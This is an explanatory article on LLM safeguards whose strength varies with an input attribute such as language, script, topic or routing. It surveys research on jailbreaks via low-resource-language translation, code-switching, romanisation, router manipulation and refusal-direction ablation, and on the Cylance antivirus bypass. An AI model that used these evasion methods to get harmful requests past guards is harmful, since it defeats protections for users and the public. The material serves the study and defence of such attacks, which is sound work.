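# Defenses that depend on an input attribute the attacker can manipulate

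## What does it mean for a defense to depend on an attribute of the input?

Companies that offer large language models add safeguards against misuse. Many of these safeguards are stricter with some inputs than with others, depending on a property that a program can detect, such as the input's language, encoding or topic, whether it arrives as text or speech, or who the sender claims to be. Such a property is an *attribute* of the input. In some systems a designer chose the difference, for instance by sending questions about virology to a less capable model. In others the difference is unintended, as when a safeguard is weaker in Welsh than in English because it was trained mostly on English. Either way, a person who wants harmful help can often restate the request in the form that the safeguard checks least strictly.

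### The layers around a deployed model

The innermost safeguard is the model's training to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. An input that gets the help anyway is a *jailbreak*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests of this layer without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in production.

*Guards* are programs or other models that check what goes into or comes out of the model and can block it. *Truth Lies Deep* (2026), a paper on disguised requests, distinguishes input guardrails, which filter a prompt before the model processes it, from output guardrails, which monitor the answer as the model writes it. A guard may be a set of rules, a small classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) or a second language model that checks the first.

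Many systems also contain a *router*, which chooses which of several models answers a query. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a router as a function from the set of queries to the set of available models. Most routers exist to save money. The usual design has a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. The router estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer, and uses that model only if the probability reaches a threshold that the operator sets.

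Routing can also serve safety. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier that screens Claude Fable 5's traffic for hazardous biology, including "dual-use" work that could lead to a medicine or a weapon. When the classifier flags a request, the system routes it to Claude Opus 5, which is less useful to a malicious user.

Developers stack these layers because each one sometimes fails. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth and extends it to monitoring after release. Stacking helps less when the layers fail on the same inputs, which can happen when they are all weak on the same language or encoding.

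### How to count the failures

A guard can make two kinds of error. It can flag or block a harmless input, which is a *false positive*, or let a harmful one through, which is a *missed detection* or false negative. Most guards compute a score and block whatever lies above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls a "safety margin", and it made the margin for cybersecurity wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. Unlike moving a threshold, better training can reduce both kinds of error at once. After Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it in August 2026, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally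 flagged harmful and dual-use research content.

The *attack success rate* of a system is the share of harmful test requests that obtain a harmful answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so their attack success rates on that set were at most 8.5% and 41%. A judge decides which answers count as harmful, and may be a person, a search for certain phrases or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats the judge as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 0 or 1. The attack success rate is then an estimate of a probability that is specific to the judge and to how the requests are chosen. The choice of requests matters a great deal when a defense treats some forms of a request more strictly than others.

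### The general form

Write $x$ for an input and $a(x)$ for the value of the attribute that a detector reads from it, say "English". For each possible value $v$ the system has a check $c_v$. The defense as a whole is

$$D(x) = c_{a(x)}(x)$$

The detector reads the attribute's value, and the system judges the input using the check assigned to that value.

This form of defense fails when two conditions both hold. The first, *control*, is that the sender can rewrite $x$ so that the detector outputs a different value. The second, *comprehension*, is that the model still treats the rewritten input as the same request and can answer it. An attribute that satisfies both is a *manipulable attribute*. The sender picks the value within reach whose check is most likely to let the request pass.

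Both conditions come in degrees. Let $m(v)$ be the probability that the check for value $v$ misses a harmful request, and $u(v)$ the probability that the model gives a usable harmful answer to a request that reaches it in that form. An attempt at value $v$ then succeeds with probability $m(v)\,u(v)$, and an attacker who knows the system can choose the reachable value that maximizes this product. Suppose a guard misses 60% of harmful requests in some language, but the model writes that language so badly that only one answer in twenty is usable. An attempt in that language then succeeds 3% of the time. Making the model more capable can create a vulnerability even if the guard doesn't change. If a later version becomes fluent in the language, the success rate can rise towards 60%.

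Cost-saving routers clearly show control and comprehension occurring together. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) found short additions that could be attached to any query and made routers send it to the strong model, without changing the quality of the answers. That attack wastes the operator's money. The same method can also send queries to the weak model, where a harmful request may be more likely to succeed. On 250 harmful prompts, Zhang and colleagues measured a jailbreak rate of 10.4% for GPT-4o, the strong model in their test, and 76% for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the weak one. Those models are old, and the gap will differ for other pairs. Zhang and colleagues also found that routers were easiest to push towards the expensive model, which is less worrying for safety.

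### Explicit conditions and uneven training

A *conditional defense* depends on an attribute of the input by design. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes rules for Claude Opus 5.5 that depend on the topic of the request. Higher-risk requests about offensive cybersecurity may fall back to Opus 4.8, and dual-use requests in areas such as virology and toxicology fall back to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning get no answer from any model. The classifiers behind these rules examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so the topic can come from outside the user's message.

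OpenAI uses another kind of condition to save computing power. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that in biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the content that belongs to the domain, and a slower reasoning model then judges that content in detail. Such reasoning had used as much as 16% of all computing power in some launches. Content that the classifiers miss never reaches the reasoning model, so OpenAI chooses classifiers with high recall, meaning that they catch nearly everything in the domain.

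The condition can also be about the sender. OpenAI has Astra refuse more kinds of cybersecurity requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk, and applies tighter limits on several subjects when it knows or predicts that the user is under 18.

A defense has an *implicit dependence* on an attribute when it works much better for some values of that attribute than for others, even though it runs the same program on every input and its code never names the attribute. This usually arises from how a classifier learns. In the traditional method, as OpenAI describes it, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and the classifier infers a boundary from the similarities and differences among them, without being given the written policy. The boundary tends to be good where there are many examples, but the classifier has to extrapolate where they are sparse.

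Vendors acknowledge that their defenses depend on the input's language. *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the documentation for Amazon's commercial guard, distinguishes languages for which Amazon has tuned and tested its models from those for which it has only tested them. In the standard tier, the harmful content filter covers more than 80 languages and scripts, 17 of them tuned. The classic tier covers English, French and Spanish. The documentation states that "Guardrails are ineffective with languages that aren't supported." The filter for particular words handles three languages, even where the content filter handles dozens. Microsoft reports that it trained and tested its Content Safety models in eight languages and warns that quality in others "might vary".

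Explicit dependence, such as a routing rule, is visible in the design, so a reviewer can ask who controls the attribute. Implicit dependence shows up only when someone measures the error rate separately for each value of the attribute, which requires thinking of the attribute first.

### An invented example

Suppose an operator runs a guard that works well in English, tolerably in the other languages it supports, and badly in the rest. The figures are made up.

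| Language of the harmful request | Share of harmful requests | Guard's miss rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 2% | 1.8 points |
| Other supported languages | 8% | 10% | 0.8 points |
| Unsupported languages | 2% | 60% | 1.2 points |
| All | 100% | 3.8% | 3.8 points |

An operator who tests the guard on a fair sample of past traffic will correctly measure a miss rate of 3.8%, but that rate applies to senders who don't choose their language with the guard in mind. For a sender who deliberately uses an unsupported language, the miss rate is 60%. If the model understands that language well, it will answer most of the harmful requests the guard misses, unless its refusal training prevents it.

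The average miss rate is also a poor guide to what to fix. Halving the English miss rate to 1% would bring the average down to 2.9%, and cutting the miss rate in unsupported languages from 60% to 10% would bring it down to 2.8%. The two changes improve the average by about the same amount, but only the second reduces the chances of an attacker who deliberately uses an unsupported language, by a factor of six.

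The shares in the table will also change, because they record what people did before the weakness became known. If half of all harmful requests came in unsupported languages once it was known, with the rest divided as before, the average miss rate would rise to about 31% with no change to the guard. Evaluators therefore need adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense, as well as samples of ordinary traffic.

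The gap matters more when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt were independent, five tries would get at least one request past the guard about 10% of the time in English and about 99% of the time in an unsupported language. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only rough. The GPT-6 Astra System Card accounts for repeated attempts in one set of jailbreak tests, where the model counts as successful for a budget of *n* attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them.

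Suppose a second guard has the same error rates as the first and, generously, that their mistakes are independent within each language. Together they would miss 0.04% of harmful requests in English, but 36% in unsupported languages. Adding a layer cuts the miss rate by a larger factor where the layers are already strong, and two guards trained on similar data tend to be strong on the same inputs.

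The operator could block every request in an unsupported language. This would stop attackers from using those languages to get past the defense, as long as the detector always recognised them, but every harmless request in those languages would become a false positive. Harmless requests will normally be the great majority, so operators rarely apply the strictest treatment to everything unfamiliar.

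### The same error in ordinary software

MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, includes this mistake in its public list of common software and hardware weaknesses as *CWE-807*, "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision". The entry, added in 2010, covers any protection mechanism that depends on an input an outsider can alter to bypass the mechanism. MITRE rates the likelihood of exploitation as high.

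The standard example involves cookies, small pieces of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser and receives back with each later request. MITRE imagines a medical records program that asks for a password once and then sets a cookie called "authenticated", which expires after two hours. On later visits, the program skips the password if it finds the cookie. The programmer has assumed that only the server will set the cookie, but visitors control their own browsers. They can set the cookie to any value themselves, and the records page will open as it would for anyone else. Hidden form fields, which a web page does not display but the browser sends back with the rest of the form, have the same weakness when programmers assume that visitors can't change them. In terms of the general form, the cookie is the attribute, and the two checks are a password prompt and no check at all.

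Most of MITRE's remedies move the attribute out of the sender's reach. The server should store session state itself. If some of that state has to be stored in the browser, the server should encrypt it and attach a message authentication code, which only the holder of a secret key can compute, so that any alteration can be detected. Programmers should repeat on the server every check they run in the browser. They should also list all the inputs used in security decisions and consider whether a redesign could stop relying on them.

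Only part of this advice applies to language models. An operator can keep its own records about an account, such as whether the user has passed an identity check, and the user cannot change them by rephrasing a message. A seal doesn't help with the language or encoding of a request, because the sender writes the request and there is no earlier, authentic version to compare it with. The guard cannot ignore the text either, since it has to judge that text. The remaining option is to redesign the guard so that its verdict depends on what the request asks for and as little as possible on its form. This is quick for a program that reads cookies, but for a classifier that has learned its own features from data it is an open research problem, which an antivirus product ran into in 2019.

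### The Cylance antivirus case

CylancePROTECT, a BlackBerry Cylance product, used a neural network to decide whether a program file was malicious. The Australian security firm Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered the product and reported in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) that its engine turned each file into about 7,000 numerical features and computed a score from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless). A separate mechanism could override the score for a few dozen families of programs that BlackBerry Cylance had listed by hand, including a popular online game.

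The researchers judged the obvious attack, making malware resemble the game closely enough to trigger the override, to be impractical because the comparison involved thousands of features and some were very hard to change. They guessed that Cylance had at some point retrained the main network to accept the game, and that the network now rated any file containing the game's text as safer. Whatever the cause, adding text from the game to a well-known hacking tool raised its score from −852 to 999. An explicit exception for the game had probably left the network implicitly dependent on the game's text, and this dependence was far easier to exploit than the override. The malware still worked because the added text did nothing when the program ran, which corresponds to a model still understanding the request.

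The method got all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 past the product. On a set of 384 malicious files, SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives a success rate of more than 83%, and Skylight's own report gives 88.54% for its most effective variant. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a vulnerability-reporting centre at Carnegie Mellon University, puts the researchers' figure at about 85% and adds that the company's internal tests found 50%. CERT did not think the difference mattered much, because at either rate an attacker could easily find a version that worked.

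BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem but denied that the bypass was universal, saying that the technique defeated one of its anti-malware components in certain circumstances. Within three days of the disclosure it had changed the scoring on its cloud service, and it began sending an update to customers' machines. The company told CERT that it had added controls to detect tampering with features, strengthened the model against features that carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. A monotone classifier would rule out this kind of attack by construction, because adding features can never lower its risk score, but these changes don't amount to one.

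The company described the vulnerability as "fully remediated". CERT expected the patch to block the specific text Skylight had used and to make similar tricks more laborious. But it thought an attacker could "almost certainly" still evade detection by manipulating the remaining features, and it recommended running other kinds of detection alongside the product. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, but it could not check the business edition.

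## What happens when a request changes language or mixes several?

The simplest way to change the form of a request is to translate it. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated unsafe English prompts into *low-resource* languages, which have too little digital text to train strong models on. The share of prompts that got past GPT-4's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to produce harmful content, even when users had no hostile intent. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which reviews both results, reports that languages with more training data had much lower bypass rates in the GPT-4 tests.

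A request's language met both conditions for a manipulable attribute. Senders could change it cheaply, because machine translation cost two US cents per 1,000 characters. The model could also still understand the request. Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4 knew these languages well enough to write harmful content in them.

### Ten models in 79 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes the setup of an earlier version of the study. The prompts came from existing test sets and covered 14 categories of harm. Commercial software translated them, and people checked samples of the translations. Every model received the same prompts, and an automated grader marked more than 210,000 answers as safe or unsafe. Welo Data sells multilingual evaluation, so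 it has a commercial interest in the problem.

Migone's measure is a conditional probability. For a language $L$, the bypass rate is

$$b_L = P(\text{unsafe answer in } L \mid \text{safe answer in English})$$

The bypass rate excludes requests that the model already answers harmfully in English, since translation gains the attacker nothing there. The mean rate ranged from 21.9% for the least affected model to 44.4% for the most affected. Language may not account for all of these bypasses, because models often answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Some requests that got a safe answer in English would get an unsafe one if tried again in English.

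The risk was concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same across models. In the earlier version, Welo Data found that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60–90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. Basic word order made no meaningful difference.

This shared ordering of languages is hard to interpret because the languages in which models fail most also tend to be those in which machine translation degenerates. A high bypass rate may therefore reflect a garbled request as much as a weak safeguard. The differences between the models' orderings are better supported, because all the models received the same translations and the differences survived every control that Migone applied.

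The ranking of the models is unstable. Migone calculated the bypass rate under three conditioning schemes, all of which estimate the same quantity from the same answers, and nine of the ten models changed rank. This can happen when models handle different sets of requests safely in English. Suppose model A refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests in English and answers 28 of those 95 after translation, a bypass rate of 29%. Model B refuses only the 60 most blatant requests and answers 15 of those after translation, a rate of 25%, so B looks safer. But if A answers only 12 of those same 60 after translation, its rate on the requests that both models refuse is 20%, and A looks safer.

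### Answers that are neither refusals nor help

A model that half understands a request may give an answer that neither refuses nor helps the attacker, and scorers differ widely on whether such answers count as successful attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tried 50 requests in low-resource languages on each of three models. A search for refusal phrases counted 144 of the 150 answers as successful attacks (96.0%), a fine-tuned scoring model counted 94 (62.7%), and a third scorer counted 4 (2.7%). Translation was the most effective of eight attacks according to the first two scorers and the least effective according to the third. The researchers then read 50 answers that the fine-tuned scorer had selected from Vicuna, an older open model. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English.

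The choice of scorer may also explain why two studies of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, got such different results. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers to 375 translated ones (9.3%), with five to eight each in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) report a 100% attack success rate in Yoruba on *Minionese*, a test set covering 18 languages.

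The two studies used different prompts and translation systems, and they also counted different things. The first counted answers that a guard model labelled unsafe. Ifebi and colleagues counted every coherent answer that a classifier did not label a refusal. Their coherence filter checked the answer's language, characters and length, so a fluent answer to the wrong question would pass. Their figure is best read as the rate at which refusal failed, an upper limit on how often an attacker got something useful.

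A model can also seem safer than it is in a language it understands or writes poorly. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested Punjabi prompts about illegal activity, combined with persuasion techniques. The average attack success rate was 68.89% when the model could answer in any language and 82.22% when it had to answer in English. Some of the apparent safety in Punjabi may therefore have come from an inability to write good Punjabi, and could disappear as models improve.

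A better test would report two numbers for each language: the share of answers that address the request, and the share of those answers that are harmful. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) credits Shen and colleagues with making this distinction earlier, though only for requests written entirely in one language.

### Models that are least safe in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the causes of failure with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. In their version the model is the student, the harmful prompt is the question, and a safe response is a correct answer:

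$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Model $j$ has a general safety level $\theta_j$ and an adjustment $\delta_{jL}$ for language $L$. Prompt $i$ has a difficulty $\beta_i$ in English, and $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply it separates safe models from unsafe ones. $\gamma_L$ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and $\tau_{iL}$ is the remaining difficulty of that prompt in that language. A large $\tau_{iL}$ may indicate a bad translation or a concept that is hard to express in that language.

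The group collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, consistent with the earlier studies. But 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 of the Grok ones. Grok's jailbreak rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The 61 configurations are only 16 base models run at different sampling settings, so the 22 represent far fewer independent cases. On a second test set, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, this time including more GPT configurations and fewer Grok ones.

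Grok misunderstood too few requests to explain why it seemed safer in Bengali. The group found that it misunderstood the request in just 2.2% of its responses.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, although severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values. This is compatible with Migone's finding about degenerate translations because most of the ten languages here, such as Chinese, Italian and Korean, have good machine translation, whereas Migone chose 78 languages for which data is scarce.

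Some recent open models resist translated attacks almost as well as English ones. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers languages including Albanian, Amharic, Armenian, Basque, Belarusian and Bengali, attack success rates in those six never exceeded 0.6% for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters or 2.4% for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Olmo-32B, another open model, reached 25.8% in Albanian but 3.0% in Chinese. Weakness outside English evidently results from how developers train a model, and they can largely remove it, at least for direct requests.

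Language may matter less over a longer conversation. In the multi-turn tests in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), between 69% and 85% of English conversations with Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok turned harmful, compared with 50% to 70% in Kiswahili and 56% to 89% in isiXhosa. The 9 to 13 conversations per language are too few to rank the languages, but the models' safeguards failed so often in English that translation had little protection to remove.

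### How safety and language overlap inside a model

Refusal training might depend on language because a model's internal signals for harm also partly encode language. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) looked for this overlap in three open models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT) and eight languages (English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi).

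As a language model processes text, each layer reads and adds to a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Individual numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that re-expresses the list $x$ as a much longer list $h$, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs the original:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

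ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $h$ is a *feature*. When a feature is active, it pushes the residual stream in the direction given by the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Because few features are active at once, researchers can often link a feature to a recognisable property of the text.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar gave the models translated questions about hazardous uses of technology, and a panel of language models judged whether each answer was harmful. At every layer, they took the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and calculated how much information each feature carried about whether the answer would be harmful. The five features that best predicted a harmful answer became the *harm features* for that language and layer, and the five that best predicted a safe answer became the *harmless features*. They found five *language features* in the same way,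 choosing those that best distinguished prompts in one language, such as Hindi, from all the others.

They compared two sets of features, $A$ and $B$, in two ways. The Jaccard overlap, $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$, shows how many features the sets share. Two sets of five with one feature in common score 1/9, or about 0.11. But separate features can still push the residual stream in nearly the same direction, so the second measure compares their directions $w$:

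$$S(A,B) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{a \in A} \max_{b \in B}\, \cos(w_a, w_b)$$

The similarity of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. The formula finds the most similar direction in $B$ for each of the five features in $A$, then averages the five similarities. A value of 1 means every feature in $A$ has an exact match in $B$.

In all three models, the features that predicted harmful and harmless answers were most informative in the late layers. In Llama and Qwen, the overlap between harm features and language features was also high there, with average similarities of about 0.30 and 0.34. The similarity reached 0.57 for Hindi in Qwen. In Gemma's late layers, it was only 0.08 to 0.13, and in six of the eight languages the two sets had no features in common.

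Experiments showed that the overlap has practical effects. When the researchers switched off the harm features for Hindi, all three models gave harmful answers less often. Gemma kept answering in Hindi, and 95% of its answers stayed fully fluent. Llama and Qwen drifted out of Hindi, and 76% and 79% of their answers, respectively, were fully fluent. The researchers also replaced Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones at a single layer. The answers stayed in Vietnamese in Llama, where the two sets of features were almost unrelated, but most of the output changed language in Qwen, where they were very similar.

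The cause of Gemma's difference is unknown. Upadhyaya and Sikdar suggest training data, safety training and architecture as possible causes. The choice of autoencoders may also contribute, because they trained their own for Llama and Qwen but used publicly released ones for Gemma, and different autoencoders can find different features in the same model. They compared each model's values with its own average, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

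The study suggests a plausible way that a defense could implicitly depend on language. If the direction that signals harm also partly signals Hindi, changing the language can change the strength of the harm signal. But Upadhyaya and Sikdar tested how this overlap affects edits to the model, not whether languages with more overlap are easier to use for jailbreaks. None of their eight languages is as scarce in training data as Yoruba.

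### The refusal direction

An earlier result seems to suggest the opposite. Researchers can find a *refusal direction* by averaging a model's residual stream over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. If they remove this direction as the model runs, the model stops refusing. Adding it can make the model refuse. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether this direction is specific to a language. They removed the English direction while models answered harmful prompts in other languages, then did the same with directions taken from German, Chinese and Thai. Each time, compliance rose to around 90% or higher in every language tested.

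The claim covers *safety-aligned* languages, in which the model already refuses almost all harmful requests, but an attacker will look for languages in which it doesn't. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that the unmodified model complied with, and a silhouette score, which is higher when harmful and harmless prompts form more distinct clusters inside the model.

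| Language | Compliance with harmful prompts | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

The English direction worked almost perfectly in Belarusian, where removing it raised compliance from 24% to 99% and adding it lowered compliance to 1%. In Bashkir and Tajik, adding it still left compliance at 41% and 43%. Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik were of little use in any language. Removing the Bashkir direction left English compliance at 6%, close to its original level. When the model barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in a language, subtracting the average for one group from the average for the other yields mostly noise.

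Ifebi and colleagues studied where refusal breaks down across languages in three small models. They assumed that a model refuses when its internal state passes a threshold along the refusal direction. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from the same internal state whether a prompt was harmful. In languages such as Hindi and Turkish, the probes worked well even where the models complied with many harmful requests, so the internal state contained information about the harm but did not pass the threshold. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes performed close to chance in the later layers.

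The universal refusal direction is mostly compatible with the overlap between safety and language features. Wang and colleagues show that aligned languages share a refusal mechanism, since disabling it in one disables it in the rest. Requests in different languages could still activate that mechanism to different degrees, and Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining jailbreaks to poor separation of harmful and harmless prompts outside English. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found overlap in the features that feed into a response, and many language-specific features could still act through one common direction.

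The two studies disagree about English. Wang and colleagues found refusal directions roughly parallel across languages. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that English safety features were the least similar to those of other languages, with late-layer similarities below 0.25 in every model. Some of the disagreement may come from the method, since five features per language are a small sample of whatever makes up a refusal direction. Until someone measures both refusal directions and safety features in the same models and languages, it would be unwise to assume that safety training in English will carry over to other languages.

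### Why one language label fails on mixed text

*Code-switching* means using two or more languages in one text or utterance. Many guards and routers first identify the language of a message, and the usual tools return a single label. In the general form's notation, $a(x)$ takes one value, and the system applies the check for that value to the entire message.

Suppose a message is in English except for the few words that make it harmful, which are in Zulu. The detector will probably label the message "English", and the English check may not recognize the Zulu words. The label correctly identifies the main language, but not the language of the harmful words.

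Labelling every word separately is harder, and tools have only recently become good at it. In *MixLID*, Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to label each token (a word or part of a word) with one of 111 combinations of language and script. They first trained it on about 123 million single-language examples, giving each word its sentence's label. They then added about 634,000 mixed-language examples, some real and some made by swapping English words with loanwords derived from them in other languages.

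On a test set of eleven language pairs, MixLID labelled 93.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 71.6% for the best of the three older tools. Before the second stage of training, it scored only 53.8%. Accuracy was lowest for Danish mixed with English, at 83.3%. Even at the average rate, a 20-word message would contain one or two wrong labels, and a single word can decide whether a request is harmful.

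The tested pairs were mostly European languages with English, plus a few involving Turkish, Indonesian and Chinese. Hong and colleagues caution that other combinations need further testing. They built MixLID to sort and measure text and did not test it against people trying to mislead it. Even with perfect labels, a guard would still need a way to check mixed text. If it sent the English words to one check and the Zulu words to another, it might miss a harmful sentence because each fragment could be harmless on its own.

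### Experiments with code-switching

Yoo, Yang and Lee (2025), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, generated harmful requests that combined up to ten languages in one query and tried them on ten models. The mixed requests produced 46.7% more successful attacks than standard English requests. If this is a relative increase, an attack success rate of 10% would rise to about 15%, and a rate of 40% to about 59%. The method also beat earlier multilingual attacks, which suggests that mixing languages makes attacks more effective than translation alone.

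Yoo and colleagues separately examined how well the same models understand and write mixed-language text. The 46.7% figure, however, combines comprehension and refusal, because an attack succeeds only if the model both understands the request and fails to refuse it. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* points out that Yoo and colleagues mixed languages token by token and did not assign them separately to different parts of the request. Their results therefore don't show whether it matters that the harmful words, in particular, are in a weaker language.

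Real bilingual speech is more orderly than a query that mixes ten languages. In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) based their prompts on a linguistic theory in which one language supplies the grammar and the other supplies words where the grammar allows them. About 60% of each prompt was in one of ten languages, such as Hindi, Arabic or German, and the rest was in English. One set of 814 prompts concerned harms recognised across cultures, and a second set of about 300 concerned local sensitivities such as caste. GPT-4o judged the answers.

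| Model | General harms, unmixed | General harms, mixed | Local harms, unmixed | Local harms, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4B | 9.2% | 67.6% | 36.6% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 49.1% | 74.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.2% | 72.1% | 74.2% | 84.7% |

The paper's text gives slightly different averages for phi-4B on general harms, a rise from 9.46% to 69.08%, but the increase is about sevenfold either way. These are small models, and the same experiment on a current commercial model could give quite different results.

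To find out why the answers changed, Banerjee and colleagues estimated how much each word of a prompt influenced the output. They scored each word as one divided by its influence rank and compared the scores before and after mixing languages. Words that signalled harm in English tended to lose influence when they appeared in the other language. In one Hindi example, the raw influence of the word for damage fell from 0.92 to 0.33.

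This could mean that the model interpreted the word correctly but did not associate it with harm, which would be a safety failure. It could equally mean that the model could hardly interpret the word. GPT-4o's judgments don't distinguish between these explanations, because it was instructed to judge whether an answer violated norms of respect, safety or neutrality, and a muddled answer that happened to be offensive would count. The comparison is also mainly with English prompts. Most of each mixed prompt was in another language, so translation may explain the increase as much as mixing does.

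Mixing languages, or code-switching, does not always help an attacker. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreak tests for African languages, reports results for code-switching attacks in six of those languages. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old commercial model, the attack success rate fell by 5.5 points in Hausa, rose by 5.3 in Yoruba and changed by only 0.3 on average.

### Changing the script

Mixed text often comes with a change of script. Many people write Urdu, Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters when they chat online. This is a form of *transliteration*, writing the sounds of a language in another alphabet. In *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, Jamil and Rafi (2026) studied Roman Urdu, the Latin-letter form of Urdu. They expressed the same intent in English, in Roman Urdu, and in a mixture of the two, and tested whether seven models would detect a safety concern.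 The test covered passive suicidal thoughts, psychological distress, threats, and emotional manipulation.

Detection was worse in both non-English forms, and the largest failures involved passive suicidal thoughts. Most of the people affected are not attackers. Someone who writes indirectly about not wanting to live may not get the response that the same words would get in English.

Models trained to follow instructions or to reason did better, and Jamil and Rafi take this as a sign that the failures come from gaps in safety training, not inherent limits. The test partly supports this, since some models succeeded and the text must therefore contain enough information to recognise the concern. But the stronger models may also read Roman Urdu better, and ruling that out would require asking the failing models what the messages meant.

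Ifebi and colleagues compared transliteration with other changes on the same 385 harmful requests. When they converted the requests to Latin letters, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 99% of those in Korean and Hindi and 97% of those in Chinese. Code-switching, in which they translated only the part of each request that distinguished it from a harmless version, had a more even effect across languages. Llama failed to refuse 82% of the requests when that part was in Yoruba and 85% when it was in Zulu.

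They think the two methods work differently. Converting a request to Latin letters seems to destroy the model's internal representation of harm before the refusal mechanism can use it, while code-switching seems to disrupt how the model identifies the language. The first explanation raises a problem for their own figures, because a model that no longer represents the harm in a converted request may no longer understand the request, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still not help the attacker.

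Qwen's results in Yoruba also fit poorly with an explanation based on script. Its failure rate was 75% after plain translation and zero after romanisation, although romanising Yoruba should change little because it already uses Latin letters.

### The cost of treating mixed text as suspect

Stricter checks on any message that contains more than one language or an unexpected script would also affect bilingual people, for whom code-switching is ordinary speech. Banerjee and colleagues note that it is especially common in South Asia, Africa and Latin America. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, warn that efforts to remove toxic language can also suppress legitimate dialect and expressions of identity. Some expressions are insulting in one community and harmless or reclaimed in another.

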